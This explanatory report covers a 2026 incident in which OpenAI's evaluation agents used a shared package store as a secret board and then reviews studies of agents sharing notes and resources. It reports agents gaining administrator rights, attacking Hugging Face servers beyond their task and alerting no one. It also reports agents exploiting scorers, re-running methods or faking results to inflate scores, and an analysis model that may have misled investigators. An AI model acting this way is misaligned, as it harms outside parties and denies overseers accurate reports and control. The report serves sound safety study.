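OpenAI could also remove anything that wasn't public. It withheld the size of the agents' run budgets and allowed thirty verbatim extracts from chains of thought, compared with over a hundred in the private version, so the published version paraphrases many of them. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark. They accepted no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected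 some judgment calls during drafting.

The investigators first had about 285 records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later found that these contained only about 30% of the activity in question, and the final set had about 1,300 records. To test whether that set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They identified the likely writer of 99, which is good evidence that few participants are missing.

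Many records run to millions of words or word fragments, so AI agents did most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record it was summarising, and they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. The messages survive in the store, and the counts come from applying simple rules to them, though AI agents wrote most of those rules. Claims about why agents acted, or how well they worked together, deserve less trust.

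### How order arose

Agents saw the board only as a long list of folder names, with no user accounts, threads or moderator. Yet most messages soon followed a common form. They began with the letters "zz", because the agents' tool for reading the store listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put these messages on top. Next came a word for the type of message, such as "ask", "answer" or "idea", usually followed by the names of the sender and the addressee and a label to put on any reply. Agents made up their own names, often from their task number, which made it easy to find others with the same task.

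A newcomer could learn all this by reading the list and copying it. Wijk and colleagues also noticed that agents understood messages that seemed far too short to follow. They suggest that copies of the same model working on similar tasks already share most of the context. If so, a group of agents from different companies would need longer to learn to coordinate this way.

Mailboxes took longer to catch on. By the evening of 9 July the list of names had grown to 14 megabytes, which slowed down every agent that had to read it. One agent created a folder for its own mail and announced it, but no one ever wrote to it. About five hours later another agent ran into the same problem and, apparently without knowing of the earlier attempt, set up an inbox and asked others to use it. A few minutes later it tried to reply to a colleague's inbox, but the colleague didn't have one, so it went back to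 the main list. The colleague's first message arrived after another five hours. The earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found came later on 10 July, when an agent looked into another agent's inbox, noted that it would be shorter to read than the full list, and made one for itself. That inbox eventually received 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, 19,504 entries had gone through mailboxes.

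Agents sharing files could also overwrite each other's work. They began to post "HOLD" when they wanted others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a proposal, and they named an "owner" for each job. In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to a file that the team's project depended on. The file vanished and B did not answer. Its teammate D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D looked up how an earlier case had gone, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when no veto came. B later returned, thanked D and left the file alone.

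A veto could also restrain the group. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent, which had found the way into Hugging Face's servers, called this social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system) and vetoed it, and the email was never sent.

These rules depended entirely on the other agents' willingness to follow them, and they often failed. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another noted that many agents were ignoring a hold but kept to it anyway. A third found that someone had changed its files despite its hold, and began reversing the change and posting its own veto. D's success and these failures are anecdotes, so they don't show how often agents respected holds. AI analysts selected most of these stories and may have chosen the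 striking ones.

The agents adopted signatures last. Anyone could post under any name, and early on 13 July an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted as another and set off an action it had not intended. Within about half an hour, one agent was signing its messages cryptographically and had published a key that let the others check that its later messages all came from the same sender. In a little over two hours nineteen agents published keys, and by the end of the day they had sent 429 signed messages. Such a signature links a message to a key but does not bind that key to an identity. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without verifying it, then reported that it had acted on signed authority.

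### A coordinator nobody appointed

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived that had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger run budget. Because OpenAI redacted part of its name, Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big]. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and PHASEONE[big] began sending assignments to named agents, eventually hundreds of them. While it was active, it sent an estimated tenth of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to a fifth on 9 July and about a twentieth by 11 July, when other agents were organising the attack. These estimates are rough because they compare assignments counted in two different ways.

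Its influence also spread indirectly, because agents that accepted a job often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

PHASEONE[big] could not punish or reward the other agents, but it had time and its predecessor's notes, and the others were ready to take on what it proposed. As with posts on Moltbook, an agent may treat a well-formed assignment from a stranger much like an order from its principal. One researcher told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could also explain their readiness.

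An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so a lone agent never finds out how the scoring works. On the board, an agent near the end of its budget could arrange for information about the scoring to reach the others after it had stopped. PHASEONE[big] assigned recruiters to find volunteers. One pressed a wavering agent to honour its commitment, arguing that the agent had already lost its own chance and that the result would save hundreds.

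Many of these volunteers had already seen their flag and believed the judge would notice, so they expected to fail whatever they did. They thought they had little to lose, which makes their sacrifice weaker evidence of generosity than it looks. The agent that first proposed such experiments calculated that its own test would risk its score for little gain, and it removed the test minutes before submitting. Even so, Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that used the others' work while contributing nothing, and agents rarely traded favours explicitly.

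When one agent tried a dangerous experiment on its own environment and went silent, others posted a warning on the board within ten minutes not to repeat it. The board also spread errors. One agent thought it had found a pattern in how test environments restarted and told others when to expect the next wave. Some hurried their plans to meet it, but it didn't come. By 13 July the agents had still found no general way past the scoring, and Wijk and colleagues can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

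### The reasons agents gave for joining

The busiest hour for joining the attack was between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July, when 100 agents joined. An AI analyst read their records and tagged each with every reason it found, so one agent can appear in several rows.

| Reason found in the agent's record | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
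| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analyst judged that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other runs. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the analyst's tags and regard the two reasons as hard to tell apart. The sample also covers only one hour, when the attack was already the main activity on the board, so agents that started it or joined in the afternoon may have had other reasons.

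Accounts differ on the purpose of the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report also describes them as trying to find the solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. With 97 and 89 agents in the top two rows, the table fits either account, but the agents' situation favours Wijk and colleagues' explanation. Many agents had already concluded that their task had no solution, and a method for producing the flags had been on the board since the first night. They thought they still needed a way to make a flag count.

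The table has no row for agents following each other's example, which may matter more than its figures for assignments and help suggest. Agents often wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. One recognised it as malicious and stayed out, and another stopped short of deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A more typical agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None of the agents alerted a person. A chain of thought can leave out what actually led to an action, so the causes may differ from the reasons the agents wrote down.

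### What each cause contributed

No one has published a rerun of the test with one cause removed, so any estimate has to come from comparisons within the record.

Of the causes, the shared store comes closest to being necessary. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the store, and Wijk and colleagues found only a little elsewhere, such as on outside websites. The agents reached the internet mainly through the store, so even those other channels mostly depended on it. The replacement on 6 July also shows that clearing a board away helps little if agents can still write to the store, since they had a new one about two days later. But the store only gave agents the opportunity to coordinate, and at most 6% of those running that week ever used the board, assuming that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

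Impossible tasks largely explain which agents coordinated. Across all of OpenAI's attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agent that left the first of the May notes was also stuck on a task it could not complete.

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible, which is more than the share nobody has solved. Either their estimate is too high or models have passed some impossible tasks by an unintended route. Hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. The 93% therefore reflects both the impossibility of tasks and the extra time agents spent on them, and the published figures don't separate the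 two effects.

Training probably made the agents more likely to think of using a board. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among several agents through an official messaging tool. Its later review found that agents had sometimes improvised other channels during training, even when that tool was switched off, and that training had then reinforced the habit. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents should not have shared, rose sharply. Some of that training took place while the May and June boards existed. The July agents may therefore have been repeating behaviour that training had rewarded.

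A rough comparison of the two models points the same way. The recorded agents on the board include 1,074 that ran on the research model and 122 that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of some 700 attackers ran on the research model, about 62% of its agents on the board joined the attack, against about 29% of Sol's. These percentages are approximate, and the two groups may have run at different times or for different lengths of time. OpenAI had also trained the research model for both persistence and collaboration, so either could explain a real difference. The agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose, so OpenAI's review of its own training is the only evidence on that question.

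The number of agents matters most at the beginning, when one of them has to think of starting a board. If each agent had, for illustration, a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting one, the chance that at least one would do so is 0.1% with ten agents and about 86% with 20,000 (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). Once a board exists, the other agents only have to find it, which is much easier than inventing it. A safety trial of the store with a handful of agents would almost certainly have ended without a board appearing.

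## What do controlled experiments on shared notes and workspaces show?

Every agent in OpenAI's July 2026 test could reach the same package store, so nobody can say how they would have done without it. Controlled experiments can make that comparison by running the same agents on the same task with and without a shared place to write, or by changing only how the sharing works. The agents in these experiments are supposed to cooperate, and researchers score how well they do.

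### Reading earlier papers

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes an archive where groups of agents deposit research papers and search for earlier ones. Each group, called a laboratory, consists of agents with roles such as doctoral student or software engineer. The group reads earlier work, picks an idea, runs the experiment and writes it up. The task was to find prompting methods that helped GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, solve more of a fixed set of 500 mathematics problems. The model solved 70.2% with no special prompting.

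One laboratory wrote 40 papers, reading five from the archive before each, and its best method reached 78.2%. When Schmidgall and Moor closed the archive but left the laboratory access to papers by human scientists, its best methods stalled at 73.4% and 73.8%. The archive therefore added about 4.4 points, or 22 problems. But only one laboratory was using it, so every paper it read there was its own. The experiment shows the value of keeping notes between runs but did not test sharing them with others.

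To test exchange between laboratories, Schmidgall and Moor ran three at once with a common archive. The three averaged 78.7%, and the best reached 79.8%. Three laboratories that worked alone, with only their own papers, averaged 77.4%. The difference was 1.3 points, or six or seven problems. With three runs on each side, it's hard to rule out luck for a difference that small.

The three laboratories with a common archive also reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. The figure of seven seems to be per laboratory, so the three had probably written about 21 papers in total and got there sooner but with hardly less work. Their run cost about $280, compared with $92 for the single laboratory, and they sometimes duplicated each other's experiments. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and far stronger ones have since replaced them.

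### A forum for automated researchers

Anthropic has run similar experiments with newer models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a forum for their findings and shared code storage. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This is a small-scale analogue of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

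This is an impressive result for the agents, but there was no comparison team without a forum, so it doesn't show what the forum contributed. The 0.97 is probably too high because agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, the improvement was within the margin of error.

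Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested the effect of removing the forum. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to correct a fault in a small model, such as sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the user believes. Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. On sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap with the forum and 17.1% without it. Removing the survey of published research that each run starts with lowered the score more, from 29.4% to 20.7%.

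Each of these figures comes from a single run. Chen and colleagues call the result suggestive, but even that may be too strong. The complete system scored 23.3% in one comparison and 29.4% in the other, a difference as large as the effect attributed to the forum. The two comparisons may have differed in some other way, such as the number of methods the agents tried. If they didn't, the forum's apparent six-point effect could be ordinary variation between runs.

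How agents read a shared store also matters. In development runs, Wen and colleagues tried a database that agents searched by keyword, a remote search tool, and copying every finding into each agent's sandbox. Copying worked best, because an agent that searches finds only what it knows to look for. Nine agents produce few enough findings for copying to work, but the more than a thousand July agents turned to mailboxes because the full list had become too long to read.

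### Converging on one idea

Agents that read each other's results may all end up trying the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy and 95% of those for power-seeking used the same basic training technique.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether different starting points would keep a search for jailbreaks broad. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. Seven teams of five agents began without a human idea, seven began with one human researcher's idea shared by all five agents, and seven began with a different human idea for each agent. A language model sorted the proposed methods into eight families. The researchers measured variety by Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits if all recent methods belong to one family and 3 bits if all eight are equally common. The teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits and those with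 one shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and later all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the value when ten of the last eleven methods come from one family. The teams without a human idea finished highest, though by less than the margin of error.

Wen and colleagues had found the opposite. Nine agents that were each given a different research direction at the start kept more variety, improved faster and ended with better results than nine that chose their own. Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, so the later experiment deserves more weight, although the two experiments also used different tasks and models.

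Neither group compared variety with and without a forum, so the forum may not be what made the agents converge. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the published literature, in which one technique tends to dominate, and every agent on a team had read the same survey of it. Copies of one model would probably favour the same technique even in isolation. A narrow search isn't always worse, since breadth didn't correlate with the score across the ten faults they studied, but it is a disadvantage when a better idea lies outside the favoured family of techniques. In two further runs, a second model rejected any proposal it did not judge surprising. In the run on sycophancy, the best score rose from 23% to 34%, but the resulting method did worse in open-ended conversations designed to provoke the fault. In the run on power-seeking, the score stayed at 41% and the method did much better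 in conversation.

### Keeping false results out of the store

Some papers in the AgentRxiv experiments reported results that didn't match what the agents had run. When a program crashed, the agents' repair routine sometimes deleted essential code. The agents also sometimes wrote code that printed plausible accuracy figures based on random numbers. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the system encouraged this by scoring each draft and keeping the highest-rated one, since drafts with better results probably got better scores. They checked the code and output by hand before counting any accuracy figure. But other laboratories could read a paper as soon as agents submitted it, so some may have built on false results before a person checked them.

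In Anthropic's experiments a separate program did the scoring, which makes it harder for agents to make up a score but doesn't stop them from exploiting the scorer. In the weak-to-strong experiment, an agent could find the right answer to a test question by changing its answer, resubmitting everything and checking whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of the tricks the agents found, and agents found new ones after the old ones were patched.

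Chen and colleagues put more checks between the agents and the forum. Each agent wrote down its method before seeing any result. A monitoring model then compared the description with the code before the separate evaluator scored the trained model and the result went on the forum. Of 1,601 methods, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating. In two-thirds of these, the agent re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and one such re-run reached the top three of its leaderboard. The true rate may be higher, because the monitor that approved the code and the reviewer that confirmed the cheating both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and may share the agents' blind spots.

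A good score can also hide harm that the scorer doesn't measure. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises another study in which teams of agents produced more effective solutions than single agents, but ones less aligned with what people want from an AI system.

### Why locks slowed twenty agents down

Two agents can post to a forum at once without harm because they only add entries, but when they edit the same file, one agent's change can wipe out another's. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, a marker that only one program can hold at a time.

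Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how agents of equal rank at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, coordinated through a shared file that recorded who was doing what. To claim a task, an agent locked the file, read it, entered its claim and released the lock. Other agents had to wait for the lock to be released before making their own claims. Twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three would have.

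If an agent spends ten minutes on each task and holds the lock for four of those minutes, it finishes six tasks an hour working alone. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so a group of five or twenty can finish at most fifteen tasks an hour, the output of two and a half agents that never wait. An ordinary program might hold a lock for a few thousandths of a second, but an agent may read, deliberate and write before releasing it. Lin reports that Cursor's agents held locks for too long and sometimes failed to release them.

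An agent that failed while holding the lock caused worse trouble, because it could no longer release the lock and the others were left waiting. Some agents tried to take a lock they already held, and others edited the file without taking the lock. The July agents had a problem similar to the stuck lock when the owner of a file went silent, and one of them solved it by announcing a countdown. A lock that expires after a set time works in much the same way, but it can also expire while a slow agent is still working.

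Cursor first replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent can read the file at any time, but a write fails if the file has changed since that agent last read it. If agents A and B both read the file and choose task 7, and A writes first, B's write fails. B then reads the file again, sees that A has task 7 and takes task 8. Neither agent has to wait, and if A crashes, B can carry on.

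This was simpler and sturdier, but the project still made little progress. Agents of equal rank made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard problems. Cursor then gave the agents different roles. Planners explore the code, create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Workers each complete one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Hundreds of workers could then add changes to the same code with few conflicts. Cursor also tried an agent that merged everyone's work and checked its quality, but dropped it because it created more bottlenecks than it removed.

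Lin's post is a company's account of its own engineering and includes no controlled comparison. Cursor was also experimenting with prompts and models, and Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than the models or the scaffold. The agents' best-known product, a web browser of over a million lines written in about a week, shows that they could work side by side for a long time, but not that the code is good. The models, GPT-5.2 and others of its generation, have since been superseded. Cursor was still confident enough in the work to offer long-running agents to customers a month later, as its *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) announced.

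### One agent or several

Cursor's planners assign work to other agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT compared this top-down arrangement with others in controlled experiments. They tested nine models on six kinds of task, alone and in teams, in 260 combinations. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out parts of the task and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also allows some direct contact between agents. The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and the relative change in that rate for two kinds of team.

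| Task | Success of one agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |

Financial analysis splits easily into parts. One agent can read the regulatory news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on its operations. Each can start without the others' results. Making an object in the game Minecraft, by contrast, is a short chain of steps. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and made a wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory.

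Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computation as the single agent, so each member had less to work with and used part of it on messages. This is the fair way to test whether dividing a fixed budget helps, but it makes teams look worse than they would if each added agent had a full budget, as each of Schmidgall and Moor's three laboratories did.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The last three rows of the table fit that rule, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The study covers only six kinds of task, and when the researchers allow for this, they can no longer confirm that extra agents help less where a single agent does well. They still find that success rates are higher on tasks where a single agent does well, but that is unsurprising and doesn't show that extra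 agents help less there. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the rule holds, stronger models will pass 45% on more of these tasks, and there will be less reason to use teams on them.

In the study, a single agent failed on 53% of tasks, centralised teams on 54% and independent teams on 63%, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate. The study also estimates that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These are the figures most likely to mislead, because they estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed. The amplification factor also didn't help to predict success once Kim and colleagues took the other measurements into account. A coordinator that checks results does seem to prevent some failures, but far fewer than the ratio of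 17.2 to 4.4 suggests.

### When an error spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models a false claim in a team of agents much as epidemiologists model a disease. An agent that holds the claim passes it on at a rate β to each agent that reads its output, and drops it at a rate δ. Early on, the claim spreads if βρ is larger than δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected (it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom). If all N agents read each other, as on a shared forum, ρ is N − 1.

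If β is 2% and δ is 25% (figures chosen only for illustration), then with ten agents βρ is 0.02 × 9 = 0.18, which is less than 0.25, so the error dies out. With twenty agents βρ is 0.02 × 19 = 0.38, so the error spreads, even though each agent is as careful as before. A small trial can therefore make a forum look self-correcting when it won't be at full size.

In the paper's experiments, errors soon reached everyone in teams that were highly connected or passed messages through a hub, and built up more slowly in decentralised teams. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that centralised teams coped with errors best. The results probably differ because Kim's coordinator checks the other agents' work before using it, whereas a hub that simply relays messages can pass one mistake to everyone.

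### Conventions and committed minorities

Some shared habits are neither true nor false, like the "zz" with which the July agents began their messages. On Moltbook it was hard to tell whether agents had learned such habits from each other or from the instruction files they all loaded. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) addresses this with a game that starts without any convention. Agents meet in pairs, each picks a name from a fixed pool, such as the letters Q and M, and they succeed if their choices match. Groups of agents settled on a single name without anyone announcing it. The groups also came to prefer some names, though the agents did not show these preferences individually.

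The experimenters then added a committed minority, agents that kept using a different name whatever the others did. They counted the old convention as overturned once 95% of the last 3N meetings succeeded, where N is the number of agents. This is a demanding test because, if pairs form at random, all but about 3% of the agents must switch to reach 95%. If a tenth still used the old name, only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of meetings would succeed.

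For most models, the critical mass was the smallest share of committed agents that could bring this about within 30 rounds. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the experimenters measured it both for a convention the group favoured and for one it didn't, since the favoured one should be harder to dislodge. The critical mass therefore depends on the model and the convention, so a figure from one experiment is a poor guide to another. The Llama 3 figures are an especially poor guide to current models because Llama 3 dates from 2024.

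*Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) points out the security risk that whoever controls enough agents can make a view look like general agreement. On Moltbook, one owner's agents could have formed a committed minority on a small board.

The agents in the naming game could base their choices only on what the others chose. Chen and colleagues' agents also had scores from an outside evaluator, and could use them to replace a shared habit with a better one. On jailbreaks and one other fault, they had settled on one training technique, then switched to another when it scored higher.

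## What happens when many agents draw on the same computing resources?

A processor running one agent's job can't run another's at the same moment, whereas any number of agents can begin their messages with "zz". Someone therefore has to decide how much computing power each agent gets, even if only by making them all queue.

Developers and operators can do this with run budgets or with schedulers, which assign processors to jobs. A plain shared server, by contrast, takes jobs in the order they arrive. A rate limit caps how many requests an account may send in a given time, and the operator delays or refuses the rest, which engineers call throttling. Agents that share an account also share its limit. If fifty agents use an account limited to 100 requests a minute and one of them sends sixty, the other forty-nine have forty left between them. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the July 2026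 incident, they asked OpenAI to raise their rate limits for the second and third visits.

### Why waiting times climb near full capacity

In the standard model of a single queue, where jobs reach a server at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time a job spends waiting and running is 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both measured in jobs per hour. A server that can finish 100 jobs an hour takes 36 seconds on an average job if nobody else is using it.

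| Jobs arriving per hour | Average time from arrival to finish | Average number of jobs present |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 minutes | 1 |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 9 |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 1 hour | 99 |

If a server can handle 100 jobs in a given period, going from 90 to 99 jobs adds a tenth more work but makes the average wait ten times as long. The server can't save idle time for a later rush, so the less idle time it has, the longer it takes to recover from each rush. At 100 jobs or more, the queue grows without limit.

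Agents don't always arrive at random. Suppose 90 agents on a common schedule wake on the hour, and each submits one job that takes exactly 36 seconds. The last job finishes after 54 minutes and the average job after 27, compared with an average of six minutes when the same amount of work arrives at random.

The queue can be shorter than the formula predicts when each agent waits for a result before submitting another job. If twenty agents do this, the queue never holds more than twenty jobs, or about twelve minutes of work. That limit disappears when agents stop waiting and send the same job again.

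### How retries turn a slowdown into an outage

Most software that calls a service sets a time limit, and if no answer comes in time, it repeats the request. This works well when a single message gets lost, but when the service is overloaded, every repeat adds to the load.

When the same server receives 60 jobs an hour, it returns each one after a minute and a half on average. Suppose agents resend any job that hasn't come back within five minutes, and the server breaks down for ten minutes. When it restarts, the backlog is so long that new jobs also wait more than five minutes, and their agents resend them. Two copies of every job make 120 an hour, which is more than the server can finish, so the queue keeps growing even though the original fault is gone. With three repeats per job, the load reaches 240 an hour, and much of the server's work goes into copies whose senders have already given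 up. The service won't recover until someone turns requests away or the agents stop resending. Programmers reduce the danger by making each wait longer than the last and adding a random delay, so that the repeats don't all arrive together.

The package store in the July incident went down under agent traffic late on 4 July. OpenAI blames sustained, high-volume activity but gives no request counts, so it is unclear whether repeated requests played a part. Installing packages was probably not the main cause. The agents had controlled the store since 26 June, when one of them exploited a flaw to gain administrator rights, and they had added plug-ins that ran their own commands.

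The overload prompted the response that the alert of 27 June had not. After a new alert on 5 July, staff discovered the unauthorised administrator account and the plug-ins, and took the store offline. This also affected other users, because OpenAI paused a number of evaluations for the next few days. A rate limit per login would have helped little, because it would have slowed everyone on the shared login equally.

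### Why self-interested agents use too much

When jobs share a queue, each user's job slows everyone else's. Economists call the result the tragedy of the commons, after the shared pasture that each herder has reason to overgraze. Suppose an agent that uses x units of a server gains x(1 − total/100), where the total is the number of units all the agents use. By the queue formula, the term in brackets is the server's speed as a fraction of its speed when empty. At a total of 90, each unit of work runs at a tenth of full speed.

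An agent that cares only about its own gain chooses the x that maximizes this expression given what the others use, which is half the capacity they leave. If all n agents do this, each takes 100/(n+1) units. Nine agents take 10 units each, or 90 in total, so each gains 10 × 0.1 = 1 and together they gain 9. If they had used 50 units in total, they would have gained 50 × 0.5 = 25 together.

No agent can fix this alone. An agent that cuts its use from 10 units to an equal share of the best total, about 5.6, lowers its own gain from 1 to 0.8 and raises each other agent's gain to 1.4. The waste also grows with the number of agents. Two agents reach a combined gain of 22, while ninety-nine reach only about 1. If one company owns all nine agents, it can cap each at 5.6 units. Agents that work for different principals have no common owner, so only the server's operator can set a cap.

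The model assumes that the agents act once, don't talk, and face no penalties. People who share real fisheries and pastures can often do better because they meet repeatedly and punish overuse. Researchers have therefore tested how language models behave when they have similar opportunities.

### Language models in a shared fishery

Piatti and colleagues built the best-known test, GovSim, in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets out its rules. A pool holds up to 100 units, such as fish in a lake. In each of up to twelve rounds, every agent privately names the amount it wants, and what remains doubles, up to 100. The pool collapses if it falls below 5. The original version also lets the agents see each other's catches and negotiate between rounds.

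Five agents can each take 10 units per round forever, because the 50 units left grow back to 100. If each takes 12, the pool shrinks to 80, then to 40, and is empty in the third round. Because a small excess empties the pool, the game is a hard test of planning ahead.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models sustained the pool, and that most failures came from not reasoning about long-term consequences. Those models dated from 2024 or earlier, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which better reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models failed even when they had nothing to lose by coordinating. This fits the one-shot model above, where an agent that reasons perfectly about its own gain still takes too much.

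Letting agents make rules doesn't guarantee that they adopt useful ones. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a GovSim fishery, write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can fine an agent for taking too much, move fish from one agent to another, or expel a member. In the harshest setting, where the fishery can't feed all five, the agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. Removing a member is a much harder choice than accepting a quota, so this result doesn't show that agents would also reject ordinary limits on use.

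In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five agents shared a server with 20 units of processing power per round. Each agent could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests totalled more than 20, the server multiplied each one by (20/total)². If all five agents requested 4, each would get 4. If one requested 8 while the others still requested 4, it would get about 5.6 and the others about 2.8 each. An agent gets the most by requesting 8, whatever the others do, but if all five request 8, they get only 2 each.

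The researchers told some groups to put their own work first, some to put avoiding the penalty first, and some to do both without ranking them. Groups told to put their own work first wasted the most, but groups given any of the three instructions still exceeded the limit. Huang and colleagues conclude that instructions alone are not enough and that such systems may need hard limits. The evidence is modest, with three repetitions of five rounds. The agents could see the damage after each round but not agree on a remedy.

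### When users copy whatever works

An owner who can't watch every request may still choose which assistant to use and how to instruct it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) models that choice, with a rate-limited API as its example of a shared resource. The researchers asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for a commons game, half for users who wanted to benefit the group and half for selfish users. Each model then turned its strategies into code. A player takes either a restrained share of the stock or twice as much. The stock grows back fully if everyone is restrained, but it is gone after one round if everyone is greedy from the start.

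The researchers then simulated 512 users who compared their results with those of a random other user and tended to switch to that user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. On a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%), users who played in groups of four ended up at 91%. Those in groups of 64 ended up at 15%, and 81% of them were giving selfish instructions.

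Small groups do better because some of them contain only cooperators, whose success others then copy. If half of all users cooperate, a random group of four consists entirely of cooperators one time in sixteen. This almost never happens in a group of 64, so a cooperator there nearly always shares the stock with someone who takes more.

Willis and colleagues present this as a risk rather than a forecast, and the result depends on how strongly users copy success. In their study, users also have no brand loyalty and can switch freely, and their assistants can't communicate. The choice of model also mattered. Even when all 64 players in a group had cooperative strategies, Gemini's strategies reached only about half of the best outcome, while Claude's and GPT's did well. Overuse of this kind has already happened outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues mention that companies' crawlers, which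 collect text to train language models, accidentally overwhelmed some small code-hosting sites.

### Crowding one server while another stands idle

Agents can also waste capacity without being greedy. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job and chose between server A, which could finish six jobs per round, and server B, which could finish two. Agents whose jobs were rejected had to try again. Together the servers could have finished all 16 jobs in two rounds.

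When agents running on GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose server A. The ten that A rejected all switched to server B, which was idle, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. The work took four rounds. Each agent had responded sensibly to the same information, so they all made the same choice. The groups finished sooner when the researchers hid the request counts.

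Ezaki and colleagues then simulated recovery from an outage. Server A was working again, but an out-of-date status report still listed it as down. Agents that had not been told A might recover never tested it in 1,152 decisions, so agents can also retry too little after an outage. In one of the Luna set-ups, a 69-word note explaining that A could recover cut missed deadlines from 61% to 7%.

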